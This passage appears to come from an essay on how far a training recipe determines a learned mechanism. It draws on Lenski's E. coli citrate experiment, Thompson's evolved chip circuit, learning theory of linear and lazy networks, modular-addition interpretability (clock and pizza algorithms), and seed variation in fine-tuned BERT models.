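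The food is glucose, but the liquid also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* cannot live on when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to identify the species. Lenski's group had thought a population might overcome it, but when one flask turned unusually cloudy in January 2003, they suspected contamination, as in every earlier case, and discarded the culture even though they found no foreign bacteria. They restarted the population from its frozen sample of generation 33,000, and within three weeks it was cloudy again. This time they tested whether the bacteria could grow on citrate, and they could. Mutations known from earlier samples confirmed that the bacteria belonged to the experiment.

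The ability to use citrate had first appeared, in a weak form, by generation 31,500. Either it required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations had first made it possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these possibilities by reviving bacteria from different dates and letting them evolve again. If the mutation were merely rare, old and recent samples should have produced citrate users at the same rate. Replays from 270 clones produced 17 new citrate-using mutants, all descended from clones of generation 20,000 or later, so something in the population's history had made the ability more likely to evolve. None appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor. When an event fails to occur in N trials, its rate is probably below about 3/N, or 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell in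 this case.

The replays showed that history mattered, but not how the bacteria took up citrate. To find out, Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 clones from different generations and reported the results in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012). All nine clones that could use citrate had extra copies of a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, and none of the others did. The stretch contains *citT*, the gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell. *E. coli* normally keeps this gene switched off when oxygen is present. The duplication had placed one copy behind a promoter (a piece of DNA that switches on neighbouring genes) that is active when oxygen is present.

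This hypothesis was based on the order of the genes, and the researchers tested it by intervening. They replaced *citT* with genes that make cells glow. With these genes under *citT*'s original promoter region, the cells stayed dark in oxygen, but under the new arrangement some of them glowed faintly. Inserting one copy of the new arrangement into a clone that could not use citrate gave it a very weak ability to do so, and inserting many copies gave it a strong one. Thirteen descendants of a citrate user had lost the ability, and all of them had also lost the duplicated stretch.

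The frozen record let the researchers compare relatives with and without the ability and look for what had changed. But a list of mutations would have meant little to someone who did not already know what *citT* does, which other microbiologists had established years before. The researchers needed biochemistry and new experiments to explain the changes they found.

How the earlier mutations made citrate use more likely to evolve is harder to explain. The sequenced bacteria formed three main branches. In the branch where citrate use first appeared, 8 of the 37 tested clones produced citrate users, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the other two. Many copies of the new gene arrangement also worked much better in a clone from that branch than in the ancestor or clones from the other branches. Blount and colleagues inferred that at least two earlier mutations had contributed, and they suspected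 one in a gene called *arcB*. They could not test this because their repeated attempts to move the mutation between strains failed. Although they had the sequences of the ancestor and its descendants, they could not tell which genetic differences had contributed.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) later answered part of this question in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, by introducing the first citrate mutation into bacteria from many points in the population's history. The mutation was slightly beneficial even in the ancestor, but early on, other mutations were more beneficial and would have outcompeted it. It then became harmful for a time, and could succeed only after further mutations had made it beneficial again and competition had weakened. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* links this second beneficial period to an earlier adaptation,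 in which some of the bacteria evolved to feed on acetate that others released.

Other microbiologists dispute how rare the change was. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported obtaining 46 independent citrate-using mutants by growing *E. coli* with citrate and little other food. The first steps took as few as 12 generations. They concluded that the long delay in Lenski's flasks was an artifact of the conditions. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde point out that Lenski at first thought all twelve populations were following the same path.

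The results are compatible because the conditions differed, and a trait can be easier to evolve under some conditions than others. The engineered bacteria with a single copy of the new arrangement did not begin to grow on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, whereas Lenski's group transfers its bacteria every 24 hours. The two groups agree much more closely about the mechanism, because the rapid mutants also had *citT* behind a new promoter. Biologists can thus know how a trait works while still disagreeing about why it took so long to evolve.

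When Blount and colleagues examined 19 citrate users that had evolved again from frozen clones, all had mutations affecting *citT*, but the mutations differed. Eight had duplications like the original, each with different boundaries. In six, a mobile piece of DNA had inserted itself next to the gene, bringing a promoter with it. Others had large duplications, an inversion or a deletion. A biologist who knew the conditions and the starting clone might have predicted that the gene would be switched on, but not which of these mutations would switch it on.

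Lenski's record has gaps that a training record can avoid. The samples are 500 generations apart, and nobody can reproduce the same random mutations. Bacteria also have to grow from their genomes.

### A circuit evolved on a chip

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit under conditions much closer to those of neural network training. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. Thompson confined the search to a corner of 10 × 10 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits specified the whole circuit directly, with no process of growth in between.

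The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The task would have been trivial with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. The cells respond in less than 5 billionths of a second, while the tones repeat every thousandth and every ten-thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to measure times much longer than its cells' response times.

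Thompson knew everything about the search procedure. It began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and calculated a score:

F = ⅒ |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

S₁ and S₁₀ are the sums of the five output readings for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones, respectively. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of strings chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. He ran the process for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

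Thompson also watched the circuits' progress on an oscilloscope. The best random circuit produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying its input, and by generation 1,100 it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone only. Around generation 1,400 this tidy behaviour gave way to strange waveforms, which he thought would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 2,800 the roles of high and low output had switched, which made no difference to the score. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

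Thompson could not tell from any of this how the circuit worked, so he experimented on it. He first removed every cell that had no chain of connections to the output, which eliminated about half. Then he fixed the outputs of cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. One cell's logical output was not connected to anything, yet fixing it badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which, and the interactions between the cells that mattered remained largely unexplained.

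The written record of the search also left out the electrical details of the silicon on which the circuit relied. When Thompson loaded the best string, unchanged, into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The circuit worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to make mistakes outside that range.

Neural networks have no hidden influences of this kind, which makes them easier to study. Apart from rounding, their arithmetic is the same on every machine, and researchers can read every activation. The circuit is therefore weaker evidence about networks than it first appears. It does show that someone who runs a fully specified search, with a direct encoding and an explicit objective, may be unable to explain the result, even when it has only 32 working parts.

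Thompson's explanation for the difficulty also applies to neural networks. Human designers cannot keep track of every interaction in a large circuit, so they divide it into parts that they can understand separately, limit how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at higher levels. Anyone who knows how they designed the circuit therefore knows a good deal about how it works. Thompson's search tested whole circuits and did not need such divisions, and neither does gradient descent.

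## Cases where theory derives the learned solution from the recipe

Thompson had no theory that could predict which circuit his search would produce. For some neural networks, however, researchers can calculate the finished weights, or some of what the network will represent, from the training recipe without looking inside the network. These cases are the best evidence that a recipe can reveal a mechanism. The strength of this evidence depends on what the researchers had to assume and on whether someone had already found the answer by reverse-engineering a trained network.

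### Two weights and a conserved quantity

A network that multiplies its input x by two weights, w₁ and w₂, is small enough to solve completely. If the task is to return x unchanged, every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 gives zero error.

To find out which pair training reaches, let the steps of gradient descent become very small, so that the weights move smoothly. Theorists call this limit gradient flow. For the single example x = 1 and the loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)², the weights move according to

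dw₁/dt = w₂(1 − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(1 − w₁w₂).

Multiplying the first equation by 2w₁ and the second by 2w₂ makes their right-hand sides equal, so w₁² and w₂² change at the same rate and the difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant. If the weights start at (0.5, 0.5), the difference is 0, so they stay equal and end at (1, 1). If they start at (2, 0), the difference is 4. Combined with w₁w₂ = 1, this gives w₁⁴ − 4w₁² − 1 = 0, so w₁ = √(2 + √5), and the weights end near (2.06, 0.49). If they start at (0.5, −0.5), they approach (0, 0), where the gradient vanishes, and the network never learns the task.

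This calculation delivers the whole mechanism without any training, but only to someone who knows the starting weights.

The conserved difference comes from a symmetry: doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the network's function unchanged. According to Simon and colleagues, similar symmetries produce conserved quantities in nonlinear networks, including the attention layers of transformers. These quantities drift a little in real training because the steps have finite size. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step from (2, 0) changes the difference from 4 to 3.96. A more serious limitation is that large networks have fewer conserved quantities than weights. In the two-weight network, one conserved quantity and one condition for success are enough to fix both weights.

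### Networks without nonlinear steps

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, used the same pair of equations to solve much larger linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Practical networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The analysis divides the data into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with the pattern in the outputs that tends to accompany it, and has a strength s that measures how strongly the two go together. If the examples pair living things with their properties, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one robins from canaries. Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs were uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights were already aligned with the modes. Under these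 assumptions the modes do not interact. If both layers also start with equal weights for a mode, the strength a that the network has learned so far obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow while a is small, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. The time needed to get from a starting value a₀ to half of s is

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

With a₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 reaches half strength after about 0.75τ, and a mode of strength 1 after about 2.3τ. At 0.75τ, the network has learned only about 4% of the weaker mode. The loss therefore falls in stages with plateaus between them, as researchers had already seen in simulations of nonlinear networks. If the hidden layer has too few units for all the modes, the network learns only the strongest ones.

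The formula agreed reasonably well with simulations of linear networks that started from small random weights. It also agreed with one nonlinear network, though Saxe and colleagues thought this agreement probably depended on the task.

Researchers solved linear networks without first reverse engineering them. But these networks contain little to discover, because a chain of matrix multiplications always amounts to a single multiplication. The solution also leaves open how the modes are spread over the hidden units. Many arrangements compute the same function, and the starting weights determine which one occurs.

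### Predicting outputs when features hardly change

For nonlinear networks, theorists can sometimes calculate the outputs after training with a tool called the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. If f(x; θ₀) is the network's output on input x with its starting weights θ₀, the kernel is

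K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

where each gradient lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Suppose the output on x′ is too low by an amount e. For a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes the weights by ηe∇f(x′; θ₀), which changes the output on x by about ηeK(x, x′). If the kernel stays the same throughout training, these changes follow linear equations that theorists can solve. The final outputs then depend only on the kernel, the training examples and the outputs at the start.

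In the two-weight network, the starting weights determine whether the kernel, (w₁² + w₂²)xx′, stays nearly constant during training. If the weights start at (0.5, 0.5), the factor w₁² + w₂² grows from 0.5 to 2, so predictions from the starting kernel would be badly wrong. If they start at (10, 0), the factor grows only from 100 to 100.02. The output still changes from 0 to x, as the task requires, but the hidden unit's activation, w₁x, changes only from 10x to 10.0005x. Almost all the learning happens in w₂, which rises from 0 to 0.1. The starting kernel predicts the outputs accurately in this case because the hidden unit's activation hardly changes.

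Something similar happens in very wide networks that start with weights of the usual size. Each weight moves very little, but together these small movements change the output a lot. Theorists call this regime "lazy" and one in which the features change "rich". Simon and colleagues illustrate both by reproducing an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. When a multiplier made the output small, the 200 units turned until they clustered around the directions of the three. The units hardly moved when the multiplier made the output large, although the loss still fell.

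In the lazy regime, theory derives the network's outputs from the recipe without inspecting the network, but hardly any of the internal structure comes from training, because the hidden features remain more or less the random ones the network started with. Simon and colleagues consider this a serious defect in the theory as a model of real networks, and add that the theory often overestimates how many examples it takes to train them. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, is close to lazy. If so, the kernel may predict how fine-tuning changes a model's outputs, but this theory does not derive the features the kernel relies on, which come from the earlier training.

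### Why a network adds by rotating

The small transformer that adds by rotating angles did acquire new features during training. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why training prefers this method to others that fit the same addition table. They studied a simpler network with one hidden layer. It receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime, and gives a score to every possible answer c. Each neuron looks up a weight for a and a weight for b, squares their sum, and multiplies the result by an output weight:

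(u_a + v_b)² w_c.

The network's score for c is the total over all neurons.

The proof uses the network's margin. On a single problem, the margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer, and the margin of the whole network is the smallest of these gaps. Enlarging all the weights can widen the gaps, so Morwani and colleagues compared networks whose weights have the same overall size. They relied on an earlier theorem about training with a penalty on large weights, which shows that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalized loss approach the largest margin possible for their size. Mathematicians can therefore find the solutions that training favors by solving an optimization problem exactly.

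In the solution, each neuron's weights form three cosine waves of the same frequency, one each for a, b and c. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. For p = 71, the minimum is 280 neurons and there are 35 frequencies.

Neurons specialize because concentrating their weights on one frequency increases their contribution to the margin. A neuron's average contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three sets of weights. If a neuron divided its squared weights evenly between two frequencies, its contribution would therefore fall by about 29%.

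The waves add because of a trigonometric identity. Squaring the sum of two cosines produces the term

2 cos α cos β = cos(α + β) + cos(α − β),

and if α is proportional to a and β to b, the first part depends only on a + b. Neurons with suitably shifted waves cancel the unwanted terms. What remains for a frequency k is a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is the right answer.

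This derivation covers the full mechanism, including the features and how they combine, but not which neuron gets which frequency. Its assumptions are restrictive. The training data must contain the complete addition table, the neurons must square their inputs, and weight size must be measured in an unusual way that suits the proof. Training must also reach the best solution, which the theorem does not guarantee, although the networks came close to it in experiments. In a network with a more common nonlinear function and a standard penalty, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of a typical neuron's input wave, close to the theory but not an exact match.

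Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that gets every sum right without specialized frequencies. Their theory rules it out because its margin is smaller, but someone who knew only the task and the architecture could not have done so. Nanda and colleagues had already found the rotations in trained weights, so Morwani and colleagues were explaining a known result rather than predicting it.

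### The order in which features appear

The largest margin describes only where training ends. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how training proceeds in networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output would best match the remaining error, and the better the match, the faster it grows. The loss stays on a plateau until one neuron is large enough to affect the output. The active neurons then together reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, so the dormant neurons start to turn towards new directions. These two alternating steps give the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss. For linear networks, they reproduce the learning of one mode after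 another.

Kunin and colleagues then applied it to modular addition. They represented each number by a fixed list of p values, shifted by that number of places. Any such list is a sum of waves, and they showed that the network learns these waves from strongest to weakest. The calculated minimum wait for a wave grows with the inverse cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes that minimum eight times as long, other things being equal. In one experiment with p = 20 and a network of 18 neurons, the list consisted of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss starts at 6.56 and drops to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The network learned the waves in the predicted order.

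Most earlier studies represented each number as a list of zeros with a single 1. All the waves are equally strong in such a list, so the rule does not determine which one the network learns first.

Reverse engineering had already revealed the frequencies, but Kunin and colleagues gave the first theoretical account of their order. The account is partly approximate because, for modular addition, they assumed that all the neurons for a frequency become active together. Their proof that the procedure matches gradient flow covers only a very simple kind of linear network, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, and there is still no general proof.

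### A fractal predicted in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated training data from processes whose hidden states they had defined. They predicted what they would find inside a network before looking, by working out what an ideal predictor of that data would have to keep track of.

One example is a process that repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown moment gives each position in the cycle a probability of 1/3. The probability of joining at the fixed 0 is 1/3, and the probability of joining at the random digit and seeing a 0 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first is twice as likely, so an observer who sees a 0 should believe with probability 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next, and with probability 1/3 that the cycle is about to restart.

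Such a set of probabilities, called a belief state, can contain more information than a forecast of the next digit. After seeing either 01 or 10, an observer should expect 0 and 1 with equal probability. After 01, the next digit must be the random one, so the digit after that will certainly be 0. After 10, the next digit is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. A predictor that ignored this difference would make worse forecasts of later digits. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a transformer to distinguish between belief states even when they imply the same probabilities for the next digit.

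With three hidden states, a belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. For one process, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the output of this process and recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers at each text position to which every layer adds its results. They then used linear regression to map these numbers to points in the triangle. The resulting points formed the predicted fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

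A second process produces two random digits followed by a digit that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences between next-digit forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). For this process, the researchers found the pattern only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

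The theory of ideal prediction implies that the information must be somewhere in the network, but not that a linear regression can find it. Shai and colleagues therefore describe the linear form as an empirical finding, and they had to look inside trained networks to discover it. Someone has since set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues' derivation also covers only what the network represents. They did not test whether the transformer uses this representation to update beliefs, or find a circuit that updates them.

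Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. The researchers also knew the process that generated the data. An ordinary training recipe, such as a language model's, includes the data but not a description of what produced it.

### Months in a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used word counts to derive shapes that other researchers had found in the activations of large language models. The months form a circle, historical years form a curve, and simple formulas can recover the latitude and longitude of places. The counts record which words occur near each other, so researchers can make them without knowing what process generates text.

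They worked with word embeddings, simple models that assign each word a list of numbers based only on which words occur together. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other, the relevant quantity is approximately

Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

This value is zero when two words occur together as often as they would by chance. Earlier work proved that these models learn the strongest patterns in the table of all these values. For months, the value depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are, so it is about the same for January and March as for April and June. Each row of the months' table is therefore the previous row shifted by one place, and the patterns in such a table are always waves.

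The strongest pair of waves goes through one cycle a year and gives each month a cosine and a sine as its coordinates, which places the twelve months on a circle. Further pairs with two, three or more cycles a year add smaller ripples. If the association between months fades exponentially with distance, the nth pair has a size proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)),

where σ measures how slowly it fades, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the second pair is about half the size of the first. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. The calculated shapes closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

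The circle and the curve were already known, but Karkada and colleagues also made new predictions. They predicted that plotting any two of the coordinates against each other would produce Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two waves trace together. They also predicted how quickly a formula's error in reading off a date would shrink as it used more coordinates. Both predictions held for the Wikipedia embeddings.

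The circle survived even after every count of two months occurring together was removed. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and a handful of such words was enough to put the months back in order, whereas number words were not. Predicting the circle therefore requires knowing a broad regularity of the text, not which sentences mention two months.

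Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that a recipe can reveal what is inside a real language model. But the proof covers only word embeddings, which ignore context. In a language model, "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer. The theory does not explain how the model does this.

The theory also predicts only the representation, not how the model uses it. A model that represents the months as a circle could find the month five months after November by rotating the circle by 150 degrees, or by converting November to 11, adding 5 and subtracting 12. Karkada and colleagues suggest that interpretability may need two research programmes, one to predict how such geometry arises and another to describe how the pieces connect to produce behaviour.

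### How far the theory is from language models

Kunin and Karkada also co-wrote the paper by Simon and colleagues, which gathers results like these into a programme called learning mechanics, after the physics-like theory of training they hope for. Singular learning theory is another programme with a similar goal, but it uses different mathematics.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still has large gaps. Linear networks capture the complicated path that weights take during training but can compute only linear functions. The neural tangent kernel covers nonlinear functions but simplifies the training path. Practical networks compute nonlinear functions and also have nonlinear training dynamics, and for these theorists have solved a few special cases but have no general framework. They also lack a theory of the structure in natural data and an agreed mathematical definition of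 a feature. Simon and colleagues credit interpretability researchers with discovering Fourier features and the geometry of features, which theorists then set out to explain.

They expect the step up to large language models to be "a heavy lift" that will take considerable time, and they consider it nearly hopeless to follow individual weights in practical systems. For now they hope for theories of separate parts of the problem. One such theory already lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. The theory of another part is still incomplete. The loss falls along a regular curve as developers add data, computing power and weights, but nobody can reliably calculate from the recipe how steep that curve will be.

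Simon and colleagues also point out that people train networks to distinguish pictures of dogs from pictures of cats because nobody can write down a formula that does it. They think a mathematical theory of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

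## Experiments in which one recipe produces different mechanisms

Morwani and colleagues proved that one method of modular addition has the largest margin, but only for a simplified network trained on the complete addition table. Researchers have found several methods that give the right answers in more ordinary networks trained on this task. They test how far a recipe determines a mechanism by holding most of the recipe fixed, training repeatedly, and comparing the results. They can compare whole algorithms in arithmetic networks, but in language models they mostly have to infer the differences from behaviour.

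### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the small one-layer transformer that adds by rotating angles. It learned addition modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed the test. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

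The finished network places each number on five circles. If the numbers followed one another around a circle in order, each step would be 360/113, or about 3.2 degrees. On the network's five circles, the step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. On the first circle, each step is about 44.6 degrees, so after dropping complete turns, 60 lies at 156.1 degrees and 70 at 242.1 degrees. Adding these angles gives 398.2 degrees, which is the same position as 38.2 degrees. The number 17 also lies there, and it is the right answer to 60 + 70 because 130 − 113 = 17.

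The network has no built-in operation for adding angles. It computes the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them by multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

where w is the size of one step. A similar identity gives the sine. Each possible answer c then receives a score of cos(w(a + b − c)) from each circle, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one circle, the top scores would be very close. On the first circle, 9 and 25 are only 3.2 degrees from 17, so they score 0.998. On the second, they are about 172 degrees from 17 and score −0.99. When the network adds the scores from all five circles, 17 comes out well ahead.

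Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. The addition table gives no reason to prefer frequency 14 over 15, and other runs learn different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of these frequencies from random starting weights to a "lottery ticket" mechanism.

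### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that differ in their method, not just in the frequencies they use. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, in which the network calculates from the input how much each position contributes. In the other, every position contributed equally. Both placed the numbers on circles and added them correctly. The transformers with ordinary attention rotated angles, which they call the clock algorithm, while those with equal contributions used what they call the pizza algorithm.

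The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, with 12 counting as 0, the sums 0 + 4, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 all make 4. The first two midpoints lie in the direction of 2 and the third lies in the direction of 8, so all three are on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line. The network can find the answer by finding which line the midpoint is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

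This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The weakness appears in the formulas for the scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. It makes the score of the right answer depend on how far apart a and b are in a pizza network, but not in a clock network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle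 are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which of the two algorithms a network learns by mixing constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and varying the width of the layers. Networks with little ordinary attention used the pizza algorithm, those with a lot used the clock, and the change between them was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they used the clock. Their explanation is that the clock has to multiply, which attention makes possible, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers can easily compute.

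Attention and width are part of the architecture, so this experiment compares closely related recipes rather than repeating a single one. It still shows that two networks with the same data, objective and optimizer can use different algorithms, so a description that lists only those three is not enough to identify the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues write that small changes to the starting weights can also lead to different algorithms.

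Zhong and colleagues also found many networks that used neither algorithm. By their strict criterion, only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two, three or four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or curves in three dimensions. They left the detailed study of these networks for later.

### One algorithm or several

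Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

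The theorem works here because 7 × 13 = 91. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but a network can do something similar with waves. The wave for the first circle in Nanda and colleagues' network repeats 14 times in 113 numbers, or about once every eight. A neuron that is active on one part of that circle responds to numbers roughly eight apart, such as 9, 17 and 25, so its activity gives an approximate remainder for division by eight. Neurons with other frequencies give other approximate remainders, and the remainders together identify the answer.

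McCracken and colleagues tested this idea on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In most settings they could replace the activity of the neurons with fitted waves, or with sums of waves in the later layers, without reducing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, every kind of network tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders. McCracken and colleagues also proved that a network can clearly separate right answers from wrong ones with a number of frequencies that grows only as the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies they counted in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

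Their result makes the recipe look more informative, because networks that seemed to have learned unrelated methods turn out to follow a common plan. How much more informative depends on how detailed an explanation one needs. McCracken and colleagues compare the plan to a standard procedure for searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that clock and pizza circuits are very different at the lower level. Someone who wants to know which sums a network answers least confidently still needs to know whether it averages or rotates.

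The common plan also doesn't explain how many frequencies a network learns. Networks with a single hidden layer and fixed inputs learn almost every available frequency. Adding another layer, or letting training adjust how the network represents its inputs, reduces this to only a handful. McCracken and colleagues can cause this change but don't know why it happens, though they note that people have understood the mathematical task for some 1,500 years.

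Researchers can also agree on the recipe but disagree about the mechanism, because the recipe doesn't show which explanation is right. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work on modular addition to other mathematical operations, including rearranging lists, and proposed a general algorithm for all of them. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and others then examined networks trained to rearrange lists under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, which used sets like those in the remainder example.

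### Language models that differ by seed

Nobody can yet write out the whole algorithm of a language model, so experimenters look for inputs on which similar models disagree. In a well-known experiment, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019). All the runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added output layer and in the random grouping of the examples into batches.

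All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then gave them a diagnostic test on which shortcuts fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On swapped pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A model that scored zero had labeled the second sentence as implied every time, as it would if it used only the overlap in words.

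These are measurements of behaviour, but networks with the same architecture must compute differently inside if they give different answers to the same question. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well and that nothing built into the network strongly favours one of them.

Differences in accuracy between seeds can also be mostly luck in which examples the test happens to include. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. For the smaller size, the seeds in the top 15% on one set of examples did only 0.09% better than average on a second set. The standard deviation of test accuracy between runs was 0.80%, but it was an estimated 0.21% for an unlimited supply of similar examples, so most of the apparent variation was luck. For the larger size, the two figures were 2.24%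 and 2.08%, so nearly all of the variation was real. A range as wide as 0.0% to 66.2% is hard to explain as luck.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such differences in the weights themselves. They took pairs of fine-tuned models and mixed their weights in varying proportions:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B,

where θ_A and θ_B are the two lists of weights and t runs from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the models are linearly connected. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

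Two networks can behave identically even when there is a barrier between them. In the network that computes uvx, the weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both triple the input, but their average, (2, 2), quadruples it. The halfway network therefore has a loss of 4 on the example in which 2 should yield 6. Juneja and colleagues therefore also needed diagnostic tests to show that their models behaved differently. They found clusters of models, with low loss on the paths within each cluster and barriers between clusters, and the clusters corresponded to different strategies. On the task that McCoy and colleagues used, one cluster behaved as if each sentence were an unordered bag of words, while another used rules of thumb about syntax.

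*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues got essentially the same groups when they sorted McCoy's 100 models by whether barriers separated them as when they sorted them by diagnostic accuracy. This makes the underdetermination more manageable, because a few recurring strategies are easier to study than a new one from every training run. Researchers could learn what the strategies are and how often each occurs, even if they could not predict which one a seed would produce.

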